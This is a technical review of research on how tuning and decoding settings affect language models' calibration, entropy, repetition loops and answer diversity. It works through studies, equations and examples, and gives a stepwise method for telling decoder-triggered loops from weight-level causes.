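The weights are the same in every column. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same and only confidence changes. A tester who estimated confidence by counting replies would find this model overconfident by ten points at *T* = 0.5 and underconfident by ten points at *T* = 2. Under greedy decoding, confidence is always 1, so the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, 0.25.

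*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured calibration on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

### Why pretraining favours calibration at this temperature

Take all the questions on which a model gives its preferred answer a probability *c*, and suppose that answer is right in a fraction *a* of them. Now add a small amount τ to the preferred answer's logit on each of these questions. The average training loss, in natural logarithms, changes by

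$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\,\tau$$

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is *c* − *a*. If the model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the slope is positive, so lowering the logit reduces the loss. The best shift is about −0.44, which lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.03 bits per question. When *c* equals *a*, no small shift helps. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should remove gaps between confidence and accuracy wherever the network can learn the correction.

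The loss uses the softmax probabilities at temperature one, so training gives no reason to expect calibration at 0.7 or 1.3. Researchers testing calibration therefore have to use temperature one or explain why they didn't.

### Findings from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested language models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question when the prompt listed the options with letters. Without the list, a model splits the probability of a right answer among phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both calibration and accuracy.

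Their RLHF-tuned models looked badly calibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several evaluations. The models' confidence must still have reflected which answers were likely to be right. If they had given 99.9% to every preferred answer, a higher temperature would have lowered all the confidences together, and the tester would have learned nothing about which questions were hard.

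Restoring calibration by adjusting the temperature does not establish that RLHF only lowered the effective temperature, because this kind of check measures only the confidence and accuracy of the preferred answer. Suppose the base model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the corrected model gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both models have the same confidence and accuracy, but no temperature turns one distribution into the other.

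OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of tuning on calibration widely known. It plots accuracy against the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to answer choices in MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. The probabilities matched accuracy closely before tuning and much less closely afterwards. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have lost knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, although individual scores moved in both directions (from 57.5% to 67.5% on one exam and from 91.4% to 86.2% on another).

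Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on GPT-4, but *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a model with public weights. On MMLU, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated, while several tuned versions were significantly overconfident.

### Calibration of meaning

Most answers are longer than a single letter. A model can answer one question with "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence in the city. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group sampled answers by meaning. If 35 of 50 replies name Canberra and 15 name Sydney, the model's answer is Canberra and its confidence is 0.7. To check whether that confidence is calibrated, the tester has to collect many questions with a confidence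 near 0.7 and see whether the most common answer is correct for about 70% of them.

Fifty samples leave some error in each estimate. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will still make up 56% of the samples on average. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks about six points overconfident on such questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA, whose creators selected questions that earlier GPT models found hard). Every prompt contained five worked examples, which led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers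 drew 50 samples per question at temperature one, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset. Where simple text matching wasn't enough, they used another language model to extract and group the answers. They ran more than 650 evaluations in total.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as the large ones, and a model's accuracy did not predict its calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured it on answer letters.

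Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. These models received the examples in their chat templates, while the base models received plain text, so the format might account for some of the gap. Comparing models from the same line is more informative. Mistral-7B-v0.1 and a version with SFT were both better calibrated than a version trained further with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. SFT minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, while DPO does not tie probabilities to frequencies. This result fits the explanation based on training loss, but it comes from one line of models and one training recipe.

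### Why step-by-step reasoning breaks it

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about the loss to whole answers. They consider corrections that raise or lower the probability of every text with the model's most common meaning, by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that meaning. They prove that this confidence is calibrated if and only if no such correction would reduce the loss. They then conjecture, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds any such correction that is easy to learn.

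A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin the correction at the first token. Before it has written anything, the network needs information about how likely it is to answer "Canberra" in order to make all "Canberra" answers less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the network has this information at every step, a small addition to the network can make the correction. The network only needs to represent how its own answers will be distributed, not which answer is correct.

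That condition plausibly holds for a question about a capital city. It often fails for a mathematics problem, where the model reasons to find an answer it could not have given immediately. The theory therefore predicts that base models lose calibration when they reason in steps, and they did on both mathematics datasets.

The base models tended to be underconfident. Suppose, for example, that on every problem 30 of 50 lines of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is then always right, so accuracy is 100%, but confidence is only 0.6. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned in steps were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

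The researchers tested the mechanism more directly on GSM8K. They trained small add-on weights for five Qwen2.5 base models to output the distribution of the model's final answers immediately. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model was also well calibrated. The add-on did worst when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This correlation covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, but the test doesn't use the correct answers, so the models' accuracy can't have directly produced the correlation.

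A request for reasoning can break a base model's calibration even when the weights and temperature stay the same, so a tuned model's poor calibration may not come from tuning. A tester therefore has to compare the base and tuned models in the same answer style, which is hard to do with products that always reason before they answer.

### Long texts that become too random

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a different problem under a similar name. Let *p̂* be the model's distribution over texts and *p*\* the distribution of human texts. They compare two averages:

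$$H = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\left[-\log \hat p(y)\right], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\left[-\log \hat p(y)\right]$$

*H* is the model's entropy, measured on text it writes. *L* is its log loss, measured on text people wrote. The model is entropy-calibrated if *H* and *L* are equal. This test does not depend on answers being right or wrong, so a model can pass the test for factual questions and fail this one.

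Cao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each. The loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy per token on the models' own text kept rising. When log loss is measured, the model always predicts the next token from words that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own mistakes. One odd token makes the next distribution more spread out, which makes another odd token more likely.

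Larger models do little better on prose. In a toy version of the problem, a text derails once the model produces a token that it saw only once in training. With *m* training tokens, the chance of this at each step falls in proportion to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where α measures how quickly words become rarer as one goes down the list from the most common. Code has an α of about 1.5, so ten times the data roughly halves the chance. In ordinary text α is close to 1, and more data hardly helps. The measurements roughly agree. In the newer model families, the calibration error fell with model size at an exponent of about −0.35 for code and −0.13 for text, and in the older families the exponents were about −0.2 and 0. At an exponent of −0.1, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times the data. Three datasets are too few to establish the link with α, as Cao and colleagues accept.

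They also compared two remedies, sampling the base model at temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and using its instruction-tuned version. Both reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text, so the model covered less of what people write. The temperature that balanced entropy and loss was similar across model sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, instruction tuning had a larger effect on larger models, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy, but this pattern did not hold across families.

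The base model's entropy is a poor baseline for long samples because accumulated errors raise it. Suppose the base model's log loss on human text is 3.0 bits per token, its own long texts average 3.5 bits, and its tuned version's texts average 2.6. Tuning has lowered the entropy by 0.9 bits, but 0.5 bits of that only removes the excess caused by errors. A tester can reduce this problem by using short answers or by comparing both models' next-token distributions on the same human-written text.

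Cao and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage is avoidable in principle. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens that lead to unusually random continuations, which requires predicting that randomness accurately. It is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token.

### One question in several wordings

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested how the wording of a question affects the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version, which Meta tuned with RLHF. For each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, they drew 12 replies, either all from one wording or spread over several paraphrases. They then used the variation among the replies to predict which answers were wrong. The table shows how accurate these predictions were, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is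 perfect.

| Samples | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 12 replies | 87.5 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| Six wordings, 2 replies each | 88.1 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Variation in replies predicted errors better for the base model than for the chat model. Paraphrasing the prompts barely improved prediction for the base model, but it improved the chat model's by four or five points, closing about half the gap. Replies to a single wording therefore did not show all of the chat model's uncertainty.

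Cox and colleagues call this calibration, but their score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more variation than a randomly chosen right one. Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration". Halving every confidence would make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated but leave its AUROC the same. The study by Cox and colleagues therefore shows that the chat model's variation separates right answers from wrong ones less well, but does not show whether its probabilities are too high.

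The researchers also sampled both Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which could have widened the gap. If a model splits 90 to 10 between two answers, all 12 replies give the more likely answer 28% of the time at temperature one and 74% at 0.6. Questions whose replies don't vary can't be ranked against one another, and a sharper model will have more such questions.

The temperature also affects their measure of prompt sensitivity. They represent replies as points in a space of meanings and calculate what share of the spread lies between wordings. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, compared with about 17% for a model insensitive to wording. With six wordings, the shares were nearly equal, at 52.8% and 53.5%. Lowering the temperature can raise the share without changing the weights. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60%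 of the time to one wording and 40% to another. At temperature one, 4% of the variance lies between the wordings, and at 0.6 it is 11%. Repeating the study with plain sampling would show how much of the difference between the base and chat models remains.

### Why overconfidence is not a preference for certainty

If a base model is calibrated at temperature one and its tuned version is not, on the same questions and in the same answer style, then tuning has changed the weights so that the model's probabilities no longer match its accuracy. An ordinary reward for correct answers is enough to produce this learned disposition, so it need not reflect a liking for certainty.

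Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On some kind of question, given what the model knows, A is right 80% of the time and B 20%. Always answering A gets an average reward of 0.8. Answering A 80% of the time and B otherwise, as a calibrated base model would, gets 0.68. Under the standard formula for reward-based tuning, with β = 0.2, the odds of A rise from 4:1 to about 80:1, so the model gives A a probability of nearly 99%. A is still right only 80% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 19 points, although nothing in the reward refers to certainty or randomness.

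Under the same formula, if A and B are equally likely to be right, their rewards cancel and the tuned model keeps the base model's odds. A reward for certainty itself would sharpen the distribution even then. Tuned models concentrate on certain numbers even when no number is more correct, so a reward for correctness can't directly explain all of their lopsidedness. Raters might prefer some numbers, or the habit of giving one best answer might carry over from factual questions.

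The results with step-by-step reasoning also count against a general preference for certainty. Such a preference should make tuned models overconfident everywhere, yet on GSM8K they were underconfident.

Confident wording is a separate issue from calibrated probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined phrases that strengthen or weaken a claim, such as "I'm certain" or "I think". Models still favoured the strengthening phrases at the maximum temperature, so raising the temperature, which repaired the probabilities for Kadavath and colleagues, did not repair the wording. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which scores answers as human raters might, gave plain statements an average of 4.0, strengthened ones 0.8 and weakened ones −1.9. Training on such scores would teach a model to avoid hedging, and a model could have this learned disposition even if its token probabilities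 were perfectly calibrated. Calibration on facts also differs from matching a requested distribution, the skill that Baldelli and colleagues trained, because a model can be well calibrated on questions about capital cities and still be unable to simulate a fair coin.

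## Telling repetition loops from learned preferences

Language models sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach the length limit. Base models do this as well as tuned ones, and the same weights can loop under one decoding regime and not under another. A loop alone therefore doesn't show that tuned models favour predictability, even though the repeated text is extremely predictable.

### How a loop forms under greedy decoding

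Suppose a model has just finished a sentence, and the most likely next token, at 30%, is the first word of the same sentence. Greedy decoding picks it. If the sentence's remaining words are also the most likely at each later position, the model writes the whole sentence again. The second copy makes a third copy more likely, and greedy decoding never picks a lower-ranked token that could break the pattern.

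Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured how much repetition depends on the decoder. They used GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter base model, to continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, 5,000 times per decoding method. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. This happened in 73.66% of texts with greedy decoding, 0.22% with plain sampling, and 0.28% of texts written by people. With top-k sampling at *k* = 40, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the share from 0.78% to 8.86%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the decoder accounts for the differences between methods.

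Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase's probability rises each time it appears, even if the phrase is a random string of words. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this self-reinforcement in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model up to 100 copies of a sentence and recorded the probability of each token in each copy, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. After a single copy, more than 90% of the token probabilities were higher than before. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that had a high initial probability, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

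Only about 0.02% of the sentences in the training text repeat the one before, so the model is not simply reproducing how often people repeat themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learns a shortcut, copying whatever came next in an earlier passage that matches the recent words. This works well for names and set phrases. Self-reinforcement is a property of the weights that further training can change. When Xu and colleagues trained the model to make repeated sentences less likely with each copy, the share of duplicate sentences in greedy text fell from 14.5% to 2.9%.

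The origin of repetition loops is still in dispute. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that looping correlates strongly with repetition in the training data, and that it fell sharply when they made the model ignore some of the repeated words during training. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) reports that other researchers attribute looping to copying circuits inside the trained network, and that nobody had compared the two accounts across many independently trained models. The dispute matters little for telling decoder effects from learned ones, because training data can affect the output only through the weights.

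### Why the sampler stays in the loop

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when a sampler can escape a repetition loop. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the token that continues the loop. Greedy decoding must continue the loop if *q* is the highest probability. Top-p sampling with *p* above one half must continue it once *q* reaches *p*, because every other token is then removed. Plain sampling always has some chance of escaping.

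Plain sampling can leave a repetition loop at any token, but the chance of this can be tiny. If *q* is the probability of the token that continues the loop, the probability of another full copy is the product of *q* over all the tokens in the passage. For a 20-token passage with *q* = 0.95 at every position, greedy decoding and top-p sampling at 0.9 both repeat forever, while plain sampling completes another copy only 36% of the time. If *q* rises to 0.999, plain sampling completes another copy 98% of the time and writes about 49 more copies on average, or roughly 1,000 tokens.

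Chen and Wang measured these probabilities in eleven tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, repeating each test passage up to 200 times. At a top-p of 0.9, sampling could not leave the loop during the last ten repetitions for between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model. Under plain sampling, it could leave the loop in every passage. A temperature below 1 lowers the *q* at which top-p sampling can no longer leave the loop, to about 0.82 when *T* = 0.7 is applied before a top-p of 0.9.

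### Loops in base models

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports three continuations of the LaMDA lawyer story in which davinci, a base model sampled at a temperature of 0.3, fell into loops. In the one printed in full, the other character calls the narrator a slave to the status quo, they argue for a few lines, and then the accusation returns and the exchange keeps repeating. The researchers reported that the base model repeated itself this way more often than the tuned models did, though they gave no counts for the tuned models. Davinci was not the tuned models' true base, but its loops still show that looping is not limited to tuned models.

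*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on 700 tasks designed to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Loops of digits appeared in all three kinds of model. The base version of Qwen3-14B got stuck in them on 21% of tasks and the reasoning version on 22%. Loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Qwen3-14B's base version got stuck in these on 0.2% of tasks and its reasoning version on 5.4%. Gemma-2-27B's tuned version had more digit loops than its base version (25% against 14%) but no statement loops. Tuning can therefore make some kinds of loop more common and others less common.

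### Nine reasoning models on contest problems

The most detailed study of looping in reasoning models is *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025). They gave nine open models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. For each problem, they drew 20 responses at each of the temperatures 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They used each model's default top-p and top-k, with no repetition penalty.

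Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. When they tried a looser rule of 10 tokens and 10 appearances, the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were harmless, such as math solutions that kept using the same expression.

Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. The table shows the rates under greedy decoding.

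| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The two OpenThinker3 models were trained to imitate text written by QwQ-32B, their teacher. Pipis and colleagues argue that a student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. The gap between 30% and 4% therefore points to errors in what the student learned. Twenty greedy responses to one problem are nearly identical, so each rate effectively rests on about 60 cases and could easily be off by several percentage points. That uncertainty could explain the gap between the two Phi-4 models, but it is too small to explain the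 gap between teacher and student.

Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. These were the five hardest and five easiest problems from each of the four exams, ranked by a model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems, because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it.

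Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between looping and model size, but their figures are partly consistent with Pipis and colleagues' results. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family, the combined rate of digit and statement loops falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it stays near 30% at all three sizes. Larger size seems to reduce looping only in some families, perhaps because large models also fail at long calculations.

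### A hard step next to an easy repeat

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways learning errors cause loops. In the first, the correct step is hard to learn, so the model takes an easier one, such as restating a known fact, that leads back to earlier text.

Suppose that, at some point in a proof, the training data take the correct step 80% of the time and restate a fact 20% of the time. The correct step is one of five, each equally common, and the learner can't tell from the context which one applies. Pipis and colleagues prove that the best fit to such data gives the repeat its true probability *p* and divides the rest equally among the *n* hard steps:

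$$P(\text{repeat}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each hard step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Here the repeat keeps its 20% probability, and each hard step gets 16%. Greedy decoding therefore always repeats, although hard steps together are four times as common as repeats in the data. The average loss is 2.58 bits. Moving half of the repeat's probability to the hard steps would raise the loss to 2.64 bits, so training doesn't favor that change. If the learner could narrow the hard steps down to three, each would get 27%, and greedy decoding would pick one of them instead of repeating.

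This involves no preference, although Pipis and colleagues call it "risk aversion". The learner fits the frequencies in its data as well as it can, and the repeat is the most likely single step only because the learner has to split the other 80% evenly among five alternatives. It doesn't weigh the danger of a wrong step against the safety of a repeat. A preference for repeating would have to raise the repeat's probability above 20%, its frequency in the data.

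They tested the idea by training a small transformer, the usual type of language model, to find paths through a graph. The start node led to a junction with five branches, one of which led to the goal. In the training data, each move went towards the goal 70% of the time and back to the start 30% of the time. The model couldn't learn which branch was correct, so one would expect it to give each branch a probability of about 14%, less than half that of going back. Under greedy decoding, it mostly bounced between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the model learned the correct one and the loops disappeared.

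On shorter branches, a 12-layer model never returned from the junction to the start under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per test and a 1-layer model about 53 times. The small models' average probability of going back was also higher than the 30% in the data. Splitting probability among the hard steps can't explain this excess. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy, common moves first and overestimate them, but they haven't tested that explanation.

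### Small errors that persist

The second mechanism doesn't require a hard step. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that they chose among the five branches at random and returned to the start after a dead end. A perfect learner would assign each branch a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities differed slightly from this, and its errors tended to persist from one visit to the next. The top-ranked branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits.

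Under greedy decoding, these small errors determine every choice. The model visited its most frequent branch an average of 11.8 times per walk and reached the goal in 44% of tests. At temperatures above zero, the goal rate rose to about 99%. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it. So the persistence can't come entirely from the model copying its earlier choices.

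Self-reinforcement then strengthens loops that have already started. In the first setup, the researchers replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that looped forever. The probability of returning to the start barely changed early in a walk, but it climbed towards 100% as a loop continued. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34 in one version of the task. A few repetitive documents in a large training set might affect real models similarly, but the graph experiment can't show that they do.

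### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

In the example with five hard steps, the repeat has a probability of 65% at temperature 0.1 and 20% at temperature 1. If the probabilities stayed the same, ten repeats in a row at temperature 1 would occur about once in ten million attempts, so loops practically vanish. But the correct step still has a probability of only 16%, so the learner needs 6.25 tries on average to take it, if it can try again after a wrong guess. A perfect learner, which gives that step 80%, needs 1.25.

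Pipis and colleagues observed this in both artificial and real models. In a version of the graph task where training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 models also wrote much longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even after most of the loops had gone. Where the learning errors were small, as in the second mechanism, a temperature of 1 brought the walks back to nearly the perfect length (29.6 steps against 29.9). Decoding triggers these loops, but errors in the weights cause them, and raising the temperature doesn't correct those errors.

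Loops can persist even at a temperature of 1. Duan and colleagues still saw digit loops at that setting, and *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports loops in 95% to 100% of very long generations under a range of truncation rules. Forcing the sampler to keep at least two tokens made almost no difference, because the second token could have a probability of one in a million. A penalty on repeated sequences reduced the rate to between 27% and 38%, but text quality hardly changed. Loops were already rare on a writing test where the models could stop when they had finished, so the extreme length probably contributed to the loops.

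Whether a model loops can also depend on its reasoning mode. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model that looped at low temperatures while writing long reasoning but never looped on a set of 20 problems with reasoning switched off. The weights were the same in both cases, so the claim that this model loops is incomplete without the reasoning mode and the length limit.

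### Diagnosing a loop

A tester who finds a loop can look for its cause in four steps:

1. Run the prompt again at several temperatures, with penalties and truncation switched off. If the loop disappears, the decoder was at least the trigger.
2. Cut the text just before the loop and generate several new continuations from there. If they all loop, the problem lies at that point in the text and not in an unlucky choice later on.
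3. Give the same cut text to another model. If it carries on normally, the text alone doesn't force a loop, and the first model's weights are part of the cause.
4. Compare the two models' probabilities for repeating and for making progress at the cut.

Pipis and colleagues did much of this for two greedy responses by OpenThinker3-1.5B. One problem asked about the alphabetical order of pairs of letters, and the model got stuck restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off before the final loop and generated five greedy continuations each from this model, the student, and from its teacher. The student looped in all five, and the teacher in none.

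The other problem asked how many arrangements of eight digits are divisible by 22. The student made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. All the teacher's greedy continuations from the first contradiction corrected the error and reached the right answer. The student's continuations repeated the error two or three more times, stopped, and later got stuck listing the same sums.

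To estimate the probability of progress, the researchers also sampled 50 continuations per model at two temperatures and asked GPT-5 to judge which ones made progress. The table shows how many did.

| Where the text was cut | Student, *T* = 0.7 | Teacher, *T* = 0.7 | Student, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter problem, before the final loop | 1 | 34 | 8 | 32 |
| Digit problem, at the first contradiction | 19 | 50 | 21 | 48 |
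| Digit problem, as the final loop began | 10 | 34 | 27 | 42 |

At the first two cuts, the student was much less likely than the teacher to make progress even at a temperature of 1, which suggests that the cause lies in its weights. The third cut is harder to interpret because all five of the teacher's greedy continuations also looped. By then the text contained the student's mistake several times, which may have led the teacher to loop too. The teacher could also have learning errors of its own.

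The position of the cut therefore matters. Duan and colleagues found that models often repeat an idea in different words before they repeat it exactly, so cutting at the first identical sentence can be too late. Testing several cuts, starting before the idea first recurs, is safer. If a service rejects partly written answers, outsiders can do only the first step.

If the weights are public, the tester can read the probabilities at the cut directly. A repeat that leads by 20% to 16% will become a loop only with greedy decoding or a very low temperature, while one at 99% will probably continue under any ordinary setting. Even a probability of 99% isn't evidence enough that tuning taught the model to favour repetition. To show that, the tester would have to find that the tuned model gives the repeat a higher probability than its base model does after the same text, before self-reinforcement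 begins, and on many prompts.

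## Measuring variety across whole answers

A repetition loop occurs within one text, but people who call tuned models predictable often mean that separate texts resemble each other. Every story may end the same way even though no two match word for word. Next-token entropy can barely change when this happens. Suppose a base model writes 300-token stories with an average entropy of 1 bit per token, and half of them end happily and half sadly. If tuning makes every ending happy and changes nothing else, total entropy falls only from 300 bits to 299, because the choice of ending accounted for just one bit.

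Gwern made this objection to the entropy measurements in the 2023 reply to janus. A grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves on every turn, all of which lead to a win. Gwern's other example was the OpenAI model whose stories all reached a wedding party. Its wording might have been as unpredictable as any other model's, so it might not stand out on a graph of token entropy. In the post for Conjecture, janus adds that the turn towards the wedding usually made sense in the story, though at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The anecdote includes no entropy figures, so Gwern was guessing about them, but the reasoning is sound. Gwern later wrote in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the loss of variety shows only across many outputs, so casual users miss it.

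Gwern suggested comparing whole samples by their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. One of the researchers behind the 2023 reply had already tried this and given up, because OpenAI's embeddings put similar completions far apart. Several later studies use embeddings anyway. Embedding scores mix topic, style and plot, so for a claim about endings it is better to define the possible endings in advance, have someone sort the stories without knowing which model wrote them, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

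### Temperature per token and temperature per text

The difference between tokens and whole texts also complicates the idea of an effective temperature. A sampler applies temperature to one token at a time. One can also define a temperature for complete texts, by raising each text's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling once. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, compare the two. For a text *y* with tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, they are

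$$p_{\text{token}}(y) = \prod_i \frac{p(y_i \mid y_{<i})^{1/T}}{Z(y_{<i})}, \qquad p_{\text{text}}(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{Z}$$

Each *Z* is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. The numerators are the same, but the token-level sampler divides by a new total at every step, and that total depends on the text so far.

Suppose a story opens with A 60% of the time and B 40%. Ten endings are equally likely after A, and only one can follow B. At *T* = 0.5, a token-level sampler squares the openings' probabilities to get 0.36 and 0.16, and normalizing raises A to 69%. The ten endings remain equally likely. Applying the same temperature to whole texts squares the probability of each complete story instead. Each A story drops from 0.06 to 0.0036, so the ten total 0.036, compared with 0.16 for the B story, and A falls to 18%.

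| Rule | Stories that open with A | Stories that open with B | Entropy of the whole text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 | 60% | 40% | 2.96 |
| *T* = 0.5 per token | 69% | 31% | 3.19 |
| *T* = 0.5 per text | 18% | 82% | 1.30 |
| *T* = 2 per token | 55% | 45% | 2.82 |
| *T* = 2 per text | 79% | 21% | 3.37 |

The two temperatures move A in opposite directions. Lowering the per-token temperature even makes the whole story slightly less predictable, the effect that Mattei and Loureiro demonstrated in their toy model.

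Reward-based tuning works on whole answers, so any sharpening it causes should resemble the per-text rows. If the first token changes from 60% A to 82% B, no token temperature could have reversed the order, but a single temperature for whole texts could still explain the entire change. When answers are long, the tests of token rankings described earlier therefore reject only the token-level version of the hypothesis. The two versions are the same for one-token answers, so the evidence from random numbers still holds.

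### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how concentrated a model's outputs are with a quantity they call the branching factor. For outputs of *N* tokens after a prompt *x*, it is

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

where *H* is the entropy of the whole output in natural units. A branching factor of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Raising *B* to the power *N* gives the effective number of different outputs. That number can be huge even when *B* is close to 1. At *B* = 1.2, a 200-token reply is effectively one of about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> texts, all of which might still tell the same story.

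They estimated the branching factor for base and tuned models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, using 50 samples per prompt. The tasks included exam questions, news writing, stories and prompts made of random characters. Tuned models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of the output, it could be ten times lower, at 1.2 instead of 12. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

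These figures come from sampling at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9, and top-p can widen the gap. The four-token distribution from earlier has a branching factor of 3.1, which top-p lowers to 2.7. A sharper distribution of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 has a factor of 1.4, which top-p lowers to 1 because the first token alone passes the threshold. The ratio between the two therefore grows from 2.2 to 2.7. Truncation can't produce a tenfold difference by itself, but sampling without top-p would remove this effect from the measurement.

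The branching factor usually fell as the output got longer, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. A model's own text therefore tends to narrow its options for what comes next, even without tuning. Tuning lowers the initial branching factor and makes the early decline steeper.

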